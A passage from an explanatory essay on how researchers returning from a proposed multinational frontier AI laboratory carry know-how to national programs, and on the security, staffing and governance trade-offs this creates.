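# Frontier AI know-how and staff who return from a joint laboratory to national programs

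## Joint AI laboratories and the staff who leave them

A joint AI laboratory is one that several states fund and govern together to develop frontier AI, meaning systems at or near the state of the art. Researchers and think tanks have proposed several of them, partly because training the strongest models now costs more than most countries can pay alone. Such a laboratory would bring in researchers from its member states, most of whom would eventually work elsewhere. Some would go to a national program, which is AI development that one member state runs, funds or favors, including the work of its leading companies. A researcher who makes that move is a returnee, even if she has never worked in that program before.

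Staff who return to national programs pose a problem for anyone designing a joint AI laboratory. All the members will have paid for them to learn skills that few people in the world have, and they will take those skills home to one member. The other members may see this as a leak, or as the reason they joined, since their own staff will also go home.

### No joint laboratory is running yet

The nearest thing to a joint AI laboratory is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research laboratory that combines public computing power with private money. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched it on 2 December 2026. *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), a release from the French president's office, puts the first round of funding at more than €1 billion. Private partners, including Schwarz Digits and AMD, have committed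 €800 million over five years. The participating countries plan to add 100 million hours a year on GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously.

EFAI has not started work yet. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected start date.

It is also unclear whether EFAI will be big enough to count as a frontier laboratory. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) projected that a single leading training run would cost about $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, though they warn that the method behind such figures is unreliable. EFAI's opening budget, not counting the public chip time, would buy roughly one such run at this year's price. For comparison, *Building CERN for AI*, a proposal from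 the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), puts the cost of a European laboratory at €30–35 billion over the first three years.

The research agenda also suggests that the laboratory will not compete head-on. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*, which seems to describe the same project under an earlier name, lists early priorities that include AI agents, physical AI and world models (models that predict how an environment will change). This matters for returnees because people learn to manage enormous training runs by managing them. Staff who spend three years on smaller, exploratory projects will go home with good ideas but less experience of large-scale training.

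EFAI's founders also promise open science. A laboratory that publishes its findings has few secrets for departing staff to take, which removes much of the problem, but publishing presumably also removes much of the laboratory's lead over competitors.

*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission want mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body. Inspectors at such a body would examine models built by others, so they would probably learn much less about building one than staff at a joint laboratory would.

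### The kinds of laboratory on offer

Most of the proposals belong to one of four kinds.

- A partnership of mid-sized powers would combine the chips, money and researchers of countries that cannot reach the frontier alone. The blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues is a detailed example, and EFAI is a European cousin of it.
- A US-led consortium would give allies a real say over a small number of decisions and leave daily control with Washington. The research organization behind Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) favors this design for building AGI, which it defines as AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks.
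- A US-China laboratory would seat researchers from the two leading AI powers side by side, so that each government had people who could see what the other was doing.
- A single worldwide facility would be the only place with permission to build the most advanced systems. MAGIC, short for Multinational AGI Consortium, is a proposal of this kind.

Where returnees go depends on the laboratory's design. In a partnership of mid-sized powers, the national program at home is probably behind the joint laboratory, and the returnee helps it catch up. In a US-led consortium, an American returnee may join a company that was already ahead of every other member's program, while a Dutch colleague returns to a country that has never trained a frontier model. A returnee from a US-China laboratory goes directly to the other member's main rival. If a worldwide facility has a monopoly on frontier work, no national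 program may lawfully use the most valuable part of what a returnee knows, so the concern is that a program will use it illegally.

### How the laboratory gets its staff, and how it loses them

Under secondment, a home employer such as a ministry, a university or a national AI company lends a person to the joint laboratory for a fixed time and expects them back. The employer keeps the person's job open and probably decides their next promotion, so a researcher on secondment has good reason to notice what would be useful at home. The laboratory gets experienced people quickly but loses them at about the time they become hard to replace.

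Under direct hire, the laboratory recruits its own employees, and no other employer expects them back. They still leave, because their contracts end, their families want to move, or AI companies pay extremely well. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative*, a brief on a plan by France, Germany and the Commission that looks like EFAI's forerunner, already counts competitive salaries among the key elements and notes that the cost of these elements keeps rising.

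Abecassis and colleagues hope to "call home" leading researchers with good pay and a sense of mission. They point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes anyone who was born elsewhere but has spent a whole career in California, so it is decent evidence of a large pool of possible recruits but only weak evidence of how many would come.

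If the founders of a joint laboratory staff it with people who bring skills they learned at American companies, they will have a hard time arguing that nobody may leave the laboratory and use what they learned there elsewhere.

Some departures are planned. EFAI's founders want it to produce European startups, and according to CFG, the Franco-German plan included handing over the ventures it had supported once private capital could replace that support. The researchers would presumably move with these ventures, which would be worth little without them. If a member state then favors one of these companies, everyone in it who came from the laboratory is a returnee.

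The remaining option is to pay a company to do the work. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes a precedent in Intelsat, which the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded in 1964 to own and manage a global satellite network. COMSAT, a private company that the US government had set up for the purpose, managed the system for its first 15 years. It hired other companies through competitive contracts to develop the satellites. The member states put in capital and paid for their use of the network. In return, they received satellite service, a share of the profits and free access to all inventions, technical data and information.

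An AI laboratory on this model might have hardly any researchers of its own. A leading AI company would train the models, and its engineers would return to the company's own products when the contract ended, or possibly work on both at once. They would never legally leave the laboratory, so a cooling-off period, a fixed time after departure during which a person may not do certain work, would have no start date. The national program of the member state where the company is based would benefit from the engineers' experience, while the other members would get only documents. Intelsat's members also had a right to the technical data, but the people who designed and tested the satellites worked for the contractors, and no clause on data could transfer what they had learned by doing it.

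(Intelsat did face competition later, from domestic systems in the 1970s and from regional ones such as EUTELSAT in the 1980s. It would be a stretch to credit this to Intelsat's data-sharing on the dates alone.)

However the laboratory recruits its staff, what they know when they leave depends on how the directors organized the work. A CFG brief recommends teams of mixed nationality and affiliation, and cites CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which has 24 member countries and researchers of more than 100 nationalities. The brief also calls for strong security around sensitive research. Both recommendations are reasonable, but they conflict once people start to leave. Mixed teams spread skill to nationals of every member country, while compartmentalization, the standard security measure, limits that spread by dividing the work so that each person learns only what the job requires.

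### What a leaver can take

Files are the easiest case to protect against. They include source code and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone has to copy a file to take it, and the laboratory can guard against this by encrypting files, restricting which machines hold them, logging every access and searching laptops at the door. If a copy turns up elsewhere, investigators can compare it with the original and a court can order the holder to delete it. Stolen weights would do great damage, since anyone with the chips to run them could use them immediately. But file theft is a familiar security problem, and it involves burglars and hackers as much as returning staff.

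Algorithmic insights are harder to protect. An algorithmic insight is a technique or design choice that makes AI systems better or cheaper to train and that someone can state in words or code. It might be a recipe for mixing training data, or the knowledge that an expensive and promising approach does not work. Such an insight is short enough to remember, so an employee can leave with it without any trace in the access logs. Legal protection is still possible, because an employer can write the insight down, an employee can promise to keep it secret, and a judge can ask whether a competitor's model uses it. Abecassis and colleagues observe that frontier AI developers rely mainly on trade secrets and avoid patents because they do not want to reveal technical details. This makes them more vulnerable to departures than a drug company, for example, because a patent holder can sue even people who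 learned of the invention innocently, whereas a trade secret loses its value once it becomes widely known.

The last category is tacit knowledge, which is skill gained by practice that its holder cannot fully put into words. The term "know-how" covers both tacit knowledge and algorithmic insights.

Suppose an engineer named Marta has the job of keeping a large training run alive. Training a model means adjusting its weights in a great many small steps so that its prediction error, which engineers call the loss, goes down. One night, with thousands of chips at work, the loss shoots up. The cause could be:

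- a batch of corrupted data;
- adjustment steps that have become too large;
- rounding errors, because the chips save time by calculating with few digits;
- one faulty chip that returns wrong numbers without crashing.

Each possible cause of the spike has its own remedy. Marta could go back to a copy of the model from a few hours earlier and skip the next stretch of data, make the training steps smaller, or take machines out of service and test them. She could also wait, since some spikes go away by themselves. A wrong guess may waste days of computing time, and waiting too long may ruin the model. Marta looks at the curve and two or three other graphs, thinks the problem looks like hardware, and is right. She has seen forty spikes, but if a colleague asks how she knew what caused this one, she will only be able to mention its shape.

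When Marta's secondment ends, the laboratory takes back her laptop, closes her accounts and keeps the troubleshooting guide she wrote. It can hold her to a promise never to reveal the data recipe, but it cannot take back the skill she gained from the forty spikes. If a judge ordered her to list what she must not use, she could not write the list. In her next job she will look at graphs from a different model, running on different code, and spot trouble sooner than her colleagues, without using anything a lawyer could identify as the laboratory's property. The only sure way to stop her from using the skill is to keep her away from training runs altogether, which would restrict her work rather than her use of a particular piece of information.

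Her value to a national program has limits. She can rescue a large training run only if the program has enough compute (the computing power used to train, test and run AI models) to attempt one. The program may also employ engineers who have already learned the same lessons from their own failures. People disagree about how much of the craft can be written down, and perhaps more of her skill would fit into that troubleshooting guide than she thinks.

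### What the pooling is for

Whether Marta's departure is a problem depends on why the states set up the laboratory. Proposals give five main purposes, and most combine several.

- Sharing cost. As Abecassis and colleagues explain, the cost of developing a model does not depend on how many people in a country will use it. Ten countries that each train their own pay that cost ten times.
- Catching up with the leaders. In October 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the EU 5%, by the same authors' figures. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) puts the general case: no middle power can match American or Chinese AI by itself, but a group of them can keep some freedom of choice.
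- Reassuring rivals. A government with its own people inside the laboratory has less reason to fear a surprise from it.
- Slowing development under one roof. If all frontier work happens in one project, its members can go carefully without worrying that someone will overtake them. Forethought describes this as the usual form of proposals that aim to manage the risks of advanced AI, and suggests narrower limits that would fall mainly on AI's ability to do AI research.
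- Safety. CFG wants the European laboratory to concentrate on models that are robust and whose workings people can understand, work for which it thinks companies under pressure to release products have too little incentive.

Suppose Marta, a researcher at a joint laboratory, returns to a national program that is two years behind. Her return is a success if the laboratory was meant to help countries catch up, but a setback if it was meant to slow development by keeping it in one place, because another team now has someone who can keep a frontier training run going. Her country gets more for its contribution, though once enough people like her have returned, its finance minister may ask why it should keep contributing. Rivals may be reassured if staff move in both directions and alarmed if the movement mostly benefits one side. She may bring home careful testing habits, along with the ability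 to build systems that require careful testing.

A researcher's departure can serve one purpose and damage another, so people who care about different purposes disagree about what to do. Some think the laboratory must contain know-how by limiting what each researcher learns and what she may do after she leaves. Others think members should take skills home, because trained people are a large part of what they are paying for. A third group thinks the limits should apply to what national programs may train and how much compute they may use, and that researchers should be free to work where they like.

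## The view that departing know-how must be contained

People who want a joint laboratory to contain its know-how start from the argument that departing staff need to take very little with them. The transformer, the design behind most large language models, rests on an idea that one researcher could explain to another over dinner. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) saw no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to guard. Experts they consulted for the think tank RAND said that some of the most important insights could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

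An insight can also be worth more than a stolen model. Someone who steals weights can run that one model at once, but someone who learns a better training method can use it on every model they build afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A competitor that had learned the technique before its inventors published it could have improved every language model it later trained, though it would still have needed its own chips, data and engineers.

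In a joint laboratory, the loss is also uneven. Suppose ten countries split the cost of developing a training recipe that saves hundreds of millions of dollars in computing time. When an engineer who knows the recipe goes home, her country's national program gets it for the price of her salary. The program may then guard it badly. If the laboratory has armed guards and the program has only an ordinary office with passwords, a foreign intelligence service will target the program. As more people return to more countries, the recipe becomes only as safe as the most careless program that employs one of them.

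A reader who commented on Forethought's report about Intelsat suspected that it would be very difficult or impossible to stop the technology from spreading out of a multilateral project, and that this alone might make the project undesirable. The reply was that some spreading might be good. The commenter offered an intuition and no evidence, but Forethought has conceded part of the point. Its *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* lists the larger number of actors as a drawback because it could make information security harder.

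Whether this leakage rules out a joint laboratory depends on what would exist instead, since companies lose staff to competitors too. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) ranked a national project as the most secure way to build advanced AI, a partnership of the United States with its allies and AI companies second, and private companies last. This is one researcher's judgment, but if he is right, replacing several companies with an allied laboratory would reduce leaks, and replacing a secret national project with one would increase them.

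### The 2024 argument for guarding secrets

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the best-known case for secrecy, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that keeping algorithmic secrets could be worth as much to a country as having 10 to 100 times more compute. He estimated that algorithms improve by half an order of magnitude a year, so the same result takes about a third as much compute as the year before (Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use a similar figure). At that rate, a program whose methods are two years out of date needs about ten times the leader's compute to match it, and one four years behind needs about a hundred times.

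Aschenbrenner saw the staff of AI companies as an obvious weak point. Thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, and a Chinese laboratory could offer any of them $100 million to move. But he thought the problem was manageable, because probably only dozens of people at each company needed to know the details of a given breakthrough. A company could vet those people, separate their work and watch them closely. He pointed to quantitative trading firms, where an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out a firm's advantage, and which manage to keep their secrets anyway. (Many of these firms also pay leavers to stay out of the industry for a while.)

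Aschenbrenner argued that even if so much security slowed research, a country would do better to keep 90% of its speed, and its lead, than to go at full speed while rivals steal everything. A single company might not agree, because a 10% slowdown could make it lose to a less careful competitor, so he wanted all companies to accept the same slowdown.

In his comparison, he makes two extreme assumptions, that security slows a laboratory by only a tenth and that without it rivals learn everything immediately. If security slowed the laboratory by 40% and half the secrets leaked anyway, the answer could easily be different.

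Later events have also weakened the argument. Aschenbrenner expected Chinese laboratories to get stuck without American breakthroughs once they ran out of text to train on. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a step-by-step reasoning model that competed with leading American models on several benchmarks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit DeepSeek's success at least partly to algorithmic innovations, including distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). A rival can invent a method or copy a model's outputs without hiring a departing employee, so a laboratory could keep its entire staff and still lose its lead.

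### RAND's five levels of protection

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worked out in detail what keeping such secrets would take. They consulted 20 experts around a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, which ten attended in person. The experts judged whether attackers of different strengths could carry out each kind of attack, and whether a given package of security measures would stop them. The researchers converted these yes-or-no answers into five-point scores and compared the attackers' scores with the defenders' to find where a package was too weak or needlessly strong. They also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each, and revised the packages after a further round of comments.

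Eight of the panel's 20 members came from security engineering or security leadership, three were specialists in human intelligence (getting secrets out of people), and only one came from AI research. The scores are therefore well-informed opinion about threats, but they are a weaker guide to how secrecy would affect the research itself.

The result was five insight security levels. Each is meant to defend against a stronger attacker than the level below it, and includes all the lower levels' measures.

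| Level | Attacker it should stop | How the laboratory divides its knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and $1,000 | No division |
| 2 | One professional with a few weeks and $10,000 | Managers share sensitive work only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or a disloyal employee | Formal compartments with codewords, lists of authorized people and monitoring of whatever passes between them |
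| 4 | A hundred specialists with a year, $10 million and a state behind them | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, and no access to the most sensitive insights for anyone acting alone |
| 5 | A thousand specialists with several years, up to $1 billion and the resources of a leading state | Separate facilities and suppliers, and nobody who works in two top compartments at once |

To illustrate the levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a Dr. Chen, who helps choose the training data at a frontier AI company. Another team has found a recipe for training models with much less compute, and she needs to know how well it works with different kinds of data.

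With almost no security, a colleague posts the full recipe in a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Dr. Chen downloads it to her laptop. At level 1 she reads it in a well-protected internal repository that is open to every employee. At level 2 her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary of the part she needs. At level 3 someone inside the recipe's compartment writes the summary without revealing any of the techniques, and the monitoring system flags the transfer because it is the first between those two compartments. At level 4 two people must approve the request, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify her if the copy leaked. At level 5 she does not know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through administrators who are not allowed to see technical content, a security officer checks the answer, and two people deliver it on a storage device.

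Suppose Dr. Chen now leaves for a national program. If she worked at level 1 and read the recipe carefully, she can take it with her. At level 2 and above, she takes a summary of how the recipe responds to different data, and she learns about as much from the summary at level 2 as at level 5. The cheaper measures at the lower levels therefore provide most of the protection against honest leavers. The expensive measures at higher levels mainly stop thieves and planted employees from reaching material they would never have seen in their jobs.

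Level 2 relies on colleagues to stay discreet through years of informal contact, so a laboratory that worries about returnees would probably want the formal compartments of level 3. At any level, though, the colleague who invented the recipe can leave with all of it.

### Why former employees are a risk at every level

The experts judged that every class of attacker, including amateurs, could feasibly obtain a laboratory's insights through former employees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that such risks arise mainly from the laboratory's own human and process failures, so the attacker needs little technical skill. The laboratory's locks and monitoring software also can't restrain someone who has already left.

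RAND's earlier framework for protecting model weights had no category for former employees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added that category and five other new routes, bringing the total to 44. They reason that insights exist largely in researchers' minds, and that many people who leave may not realize that something they know is proprietary. Marta, the engineer who learned to rescue failing training runs, might be one of them. After three years of training models in a particular way, she may assume everyone trains them that way.

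The measures for leavers are mild compared with the rest. At level 1, staff sign confidentiality agreements that cover insights. At level 2, the laboratory closes a leaver's accounts, collects her devices, has her confirm that she has returned or deleted any data, and reminds her of the agreement. Level 3 adds a separate agreement for each compartment. Cooling-off periods appear only at level 5 and apply to people who move between compartments inside the laboratory. None of the five levels restricts where a researcher may work after resigning, although the experts agreed that departure policies deserve serious investment. This may be because the authors wrote for AI developers choosing their internal security measures, whereas duties after departure depend on employment law.

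The authors also count a transfer as a leak only if nobody authorized it. That definition works for a company, which would never authorize its staff to teach a competitor. But the members of a joint laboratory may want their own returnees to teach the national program. Unless the members agree beforehand what know-how returnees may use at home, the laboratory's security officers will not be able to tell whether a transfer is a leak or a benefit of membership.

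Level 5 has a more basic problem, which is that a joint laboratory cannot meet it as written. It restricts certain insights to people whom a single country has cleared, and it rules out routine sharing with foreign governments or staff. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave room for an equivalent vetting process, and close allies could perhaps build one, but each member would have to trust every other member's background checks. It is hard to imagine the United States and China managing this.

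### What levels 4 and 5 cost

Levels 1 and 2 are ordinary good practice, and defense contractors already work under something like level 3. At level 4, security starts to affect a researcher's life outside work. She needs approval for international trips and must disclose relationships that could expose her to pressure. Security staff combine records of her building entries, travel and messages and look for anything unusual. Someone reviews any paper or blog post that touches on sensitive work before she publishes it. She leaves her phone outside the secure area, works remotely only from approved offices, and may have her bag searched on the way out.

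At level 5, a staff member can no longer work on insights remotely. She may not discuss them outside approved rooms, even in a private conversation, and the laboratory may forbid some trips or require her to live on site. The rules allow no exceptions, even during a breakdown. The laboratory has to plan far ahead, because secure facilities can take years to build and accredit.

These rules would burden secondees most. A researcher on secondment has an employer in another country and may have a family there too. At level 4, security officers would treat her trips home and her outside loyalties as possible warning signs, although both are part of the arrangement. Her ministry will presumably want to hear what she is learning, since that may be why it sent her.

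Recruitment would suffer too. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, predicted that top engineers would sooner join a startup than move to rural North Dakota for a secret project. By one count, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China, so strict background checks could rule out many of the people an American project would most want to hire. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's earlier work on model weights, replied that the strictest level of security would apply only to small groups, because most laboratory staff never need to read the weights directly.

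That reply is reasonable for weights, which sit on a limited number of servers, but far more people have to use a laboratory's insights in their daily work. In the report on insights, which Nevo also co-authored, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that guarding insights takes broader restrictions on daily work than guarding weights does.

The experts mostly agreed that the strict measures were expensive but necessary against strong attackers. They disagreed about whether the benefit justified the cost in a particular organization. Those from the intelligence world tended to see soundproofing and shielded rooms as essential, while some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that these were worth the money. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put no figure on the lost productivity, and Aschenbrenner's 10% was only an illustration, so directors choosing between level 3 and level 4 would have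 to guess at the loss.

### Can a laboratory compartmentalize a skill?

Compartments can limit the know-how that departing staff take with them, because the laboratory has some control over which skills they acquire. If Marta learns to rescue a training run, she can do it anywhere. But if she never sees how the data team chooses its data, a national program that hires her gets an excellent troubleshooter and still has to work out the data recipe itself.

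Timing matters a lot because the laboratory cannot take back a skill that someone has already learned. If a laboratory works openly for its first three years and then introduces compartments, it will have trained a group of people who know how everything fits together, and some of them will leave because of the new rules.

Another weakness of compartments is that people from the same country can combine what they learned in different ones. Suppose a laboratory has four compartments of equal size, and one member country sends 20 researchers, whom the directors assign at random. The chance that a particular compartment gets none of them is 0.75 to the power of 20, or about 0.3%. The country therefore has roughly a 99% chance of getting at least one person into every compartment. Once they are all home, the laboratory's monitoring system cannot stop them from sharing what they know with each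 other.

The directors could keep each country's staff out of at least one compartment. But some members will have joined so that their own people could see what the laboratory was doing. In a US-China laboratory, each government would probably worry most about the compartment its own people could not enter.

Compartments also hinder research. Suppose a batch of corrupted data disrupts one of Marta's training runs, and the data team works in another compartment. She cannot look at the batch herself. At level 3, she has to wait for someone to write her a sanitized summary. At level 5, she has to wait for two people to bring it on a storage device, while thousands of chips sit idle or keep training on bad data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that restricting people to one compartment is particularly hard in AI, where researchers often need to combine insights from several areas.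 The laboratory could give Marta's team access to the data, but then the team would know most of what a national program would want to learn.

AI tools further weaken the boundaries between teams, because an internal coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may unintentionally reveal one team's methods to another. At level 4, developers who work with sensitive insights cannot use assistants that run on outside companies' servers. An assistant that the laboratory runs itself can still carry information between compartments unless someone restricts what it can read.

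Secrecy can also let mistakes survive, because fewer people can notice them. Belfield names secrecy as a key contributor to several Cold War panics, including American fears of a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" and Soviet fears of falling behind on biological weapons. This should worry a laboratory whose purpose is safety, since compartmentalization may keep a dangerous result from the person best able to recognize it. Belfield suggests protecting whistleblowers, encouraging internal debate and giving legislators and courts strong powers of oversight. The members of a joint laboratory would first have to agree on whose legislators and courts would hold those powers.

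### Personnel security in two proposals

Belfield's US-led partnership would keep its computing clusters in the United States, and American security agencies would run its physical, cyber and personnel security. He expects allies could convince Washington that their own security is adequate, since the United States already shares sensitive intelligence with NATO and even more with its Five Eyes partners (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand). He rejects a joint laboratory with China as neither feasible nor desirable.

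To show what staff might face, Belfield describes conditions at many government facilities. Investigators ask about finances, drug use and sexual preferences, and employees may need permission to attend a scientific conference abroad. They work without their own phones in cramped, windowless rooms. Some facilities accept only citizens, or even only people born in the country, which an allied laboratory could not do. Belfield thinks that such security would seriously hurt recruitment, retention and the speed of research, and that companies are unlikely to adopt it unless the government requires it of their competitors too.

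These checks are designed to catch spies and people whom a foreign state could blackmail. Belfield cites Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship who passed Manhattan Project secrets to the Soviet Union, as the example behind fears of letting allies in, though he adds that several of the other atomic spies were American. But no amount of vetting would flag an honest Dutch engineer who works in the United States for three years and then joins a company in Eindhoven.

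Belfield prefers to model the partnership on the program that developed the F-35 fighter, which places partner countries in tiers that reflect how much they pay and how much technology they receive. The partners in an AI laboratory could use tiers to decide which documents the Netherlands gets, but they could hardly keep a Dutch engineer from learning as much as the American at the next desk unless they gave her less interesting work.

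The other proposal, *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), comes from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. It discusses how to protect research parameters and prevent leaks, and uses Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens, as a precedent for how to run the lab.

The biosafety comparison works well for model weights, which a laboratory can keep inside a sealed building much as it would keep a virus, but less well for staff. Virologists go home every evening with everything they have learned about handling Ebola, and nobody regards this as a breach of containment, partly because they would need the virus and a specialized building to do anything dangerous with that knowledge. An AI researcher who returns to her national program needs chips and data to use what she knows, and the program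 may already have both.

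## The view that members should take skills home

Some people would count Marta's return to her national program as a benefit her country has paid for. They give different reasons and have very different laboratories in mind. One proposal would have American and Chinese engineers work together, while another would exclude both countries.

### Keeping rivals level

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), Goldstein and Salib propose merging a leading American AI company with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI with DeepSeek. They note that engineers from competing companies swap ideas at Silicon Valley house parties, which their employers see as a problem. They argue that such leaks are "a feature" between two countries that both need to keep up.

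Goldstein and Salib argue that a government that expects its rival to gain overwhelming military power through AI has a reason to attack before that happens, and that this reason would disappear if both countries got equally good AI at the same time. A government gives up almost nothing by sharing a finished model, because it keeps the original. But if the United States promised to share its best model, China could not tell whether it was getting that model or an inferior version. Goldstein and Salib think a joint laboratory would solve this problem as long as it was the best in the world, because each government would have access to everything the laboratory made and neither would need to worry about a better model elsewhere.

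They write about exchange inside the laboratory and do not discuss people who leave it. Their reasoning partly applies to those people too, since a Chinese engineer who goes home after three years can tell her government what the laboratory can really do, and an American colleague can do the same in Washington. However, each of them also makes it easier for their own government to build something better in secret. A hidden national program that hired returnees could start from everything the laboratory knew and add improvements without sharing them.

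Goldstein and Salib want both governments to put their AI investment into the joint laboratory, which would leave less money for a secret competitor. So their proposal depends on national programs being weak, and it would be at risk if returnees had well-funded ones to join.

The country that knows more also has a reason to stay out of a joint laboratory. Suppose American researchers know 90 useful insights about training and Chinese researchers know 70, with 65 in common. If they share everything, both end up with 95. The Americans gain 5, the Chinese gain 25, and the American lead of 20 disappears. A government that cares mainly about its lead would be worse off, even though its researchers know more than before.

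Whether that government should accept depends on how likely it thinks it is to win the race. If its officials value victory at 100, parity at 60 and defeat at 0, they should prefer parity unless they put their chance of winning above 60%. Goldstein and Salib argue that racing also raises the risk of war and of losing control of AI systems, and either risk makes racing less attractive. But a government whose companies hold most of the world's AI chips may be very confident of winning. If both governments are overconfident, both will refuse.

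Equal know-how would also leave the two countries unequal in power if one had far more chips. Goldstein and Salib accept this, noting that a country with 10,000 times as much compute could run 10,000 times as many copies of the same model. They want the two countries to have roughly equal shares of inference compute, the computing power used to run finished models. The laboratory would train one general model and adapt it into two versions, one for each country's politics and values.

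The real gap is closer to five to one, based on the compute shares Abecassis and colleagues give. If the even split covered all the chips in both countries, the United States would still have to hand over the use of two-fifths of its own, a much bigger concession than letting Chinese engineers into the building.

Without a split, sharing know-how could widen the gap. A technique that halves the computing power needed to run a model doubles what each country can do with its chips, so a country with five times as many chips gains five times as much. Chinese engineers who had learned to manage with less hardware would be teaching their methods to the rival best placed to use them.

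### Keeping power from concentrating

When a reader doubted that a multilateral project could hold on to its technology, the reply was that some spread might help prevent a concentration of power. If only one country can train the strongest models, its government can charge others what it likes or cut off any country that annoys it. These threats would worry a country less if its own engineers could rebuild most of what it would lose. Returning staff would also give members some protection against each other, because a member that was repeatedly outvoted could leave the laboratory without starting from nothing.

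Abecassis and colleagues add a political reason to expect know-how to spread, which they count as an advantage of multinational development. A single state faces little opposition at home if it keeps a technology to itself, but partners with different interests would find it harder to agree to withhold it from everyone else. Someone who wanted to contain the know-how could accept the same prediction and consider it a drawback.

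The case for spreading skills depends on advanced AI being safer in more hands. That is plausible if the main danger is that one owner will dominate everyone else, but much less plausible if a single hostile group could use the technology to kill a great many people. Forethought leaves open how an international project could share beneficial technologies widely while restricting a small class that favors attackers. The members could release a finished model that reads medical scans and withhold one that helps design weapons, but they could not separate Marta's skills this way, because rescuing a training run takes the same skill whatever the model is for.

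Another argument for broad membership is that member countries have less reason to develop frontier AI by themselves. That seems right, but returning staff also make a separate national effort cheaper. A country probably won't start one if it trusts the laboratory to keep giving it access, but it will want its people back early if it fears exclusion.

Skills may also reach countries that never joined. Marta could take a job in one, or train a foreign colleague at home who later moves there. The usual reply is to limit membership. Forethought suggests that the Five Eyes countries would find it easier to trust each other and share information. It also suggests that a few founders could have full access to the technology while later members had less.

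A small membership reduces the number of people who might carry skills elsewhere, but it doesn't control where any of them goes next. It also weakens the argument about power, because if five English-speaking countries share the ability to train the strongest models, they have less to fear from each other, but Brazil and India are about as dependent as before.

### What mid-sized countries would get

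Abecassis and colleagues are more interested in economic benefits. They write for mid-sized countries, which they call "bridge powers". The partners would pay once to train a general model and give their companies cheap, guaranteed access to it. The companies could spend their own money on post-training (further training that adapts the model to particular uses), applications and specialized fields. They compare this arrangement to public utilities and transport networks, which private firms can use without each building a power station or a railway.

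Companies that got the model could do much of this without hiring returnees, but adapting a model is presumably easier with help from someone who trained it and remembers what went wrong. Abecassis and colleagues also expect spillovers like those from CERN, with commercial returns in member countries, and argue that the money would not be wasted even if the partnership never reached the frontier. Members would still have attracted talent from abroad, built AI industries that can work closely with frontier technology, and made their governments better at using AI in public services.

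They want the members' agreement to cover industrial secrets that the partners develop together, while protecting whatever each partner brings. Lawyers can separate documents this way, but know-how can be harder to divide. For example, a French company might lend the laboratory an engineer who knows an unusually good way to filter training data, and she and a Korean colleague might improve it. The Korean engineer could not then use the improvement at home without also using the company's original method. If the company foresees this, it may lend someone else.

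Every member with something to teach is tempted to keep its best people at home, and secondment makes this easy because the home employer chooses whom to send. If all the members do this, the laboratory will be staffed by second choices. Abecassis and colleagues themselves think a laboratory needs a critical mass of leading researchers, and they cite Meta as a company that appears to have struggled to reach the frontier partly because it lacked one, despite having abundant chips and data.

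One remedy is to reward members in proportion to what they contribute. Under the blueprint, they could provide money, compute, data or talent in return for licensing rights and access. If the laboratory measures talent by headcount, though, a ministry can earn its share by sending many average engineers. The directors could interview nominees and reject the weak ones, but they would see only the people the ministry chose to nominate. Direct hiring would let researchers apply without their employer's approval, and Goldstein and Salib propose that their laboratory offer the highest pay anywhere. An employer would then lose its researcher and get nothing in return unless the members agreed on compensation.

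Intelsat, the satellite organization, shows that a technological leader may accept such a bargain. The United States was well ahead in communications satellites and could have built a global system by itself, yet it gave its partners free access to the technical information. In return, it started with 60.1% of the votes, under rules that kept its share from falling below 50.5%. Forethought explains that Washington also wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and needed other countries to build ground stations or allow them on their territory. The partners therefore gave both votes and cooperation in exchange for American know-how. They later won better terms in the permanent agreements of 1973, which capped the American share at 40%.

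American allies have more to offer in AI than they did in satellites. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and the Dutch equipment maker ASML are, for now, irreplaceable in producing advanced chips. But Forethought expects that the United States might be less willing to share a technology with such important military uses.

Much of the American know-how also belongs to companies, and seats on a governing council would do little for their shareholders. A company that lent its best engineers would probably want equity in the laboratory, or license fees from the other members. Equity would let the company profit if its engineers taught their colleagues well, though it might still prefer to keep its lead.

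### What people trained at CERN took home

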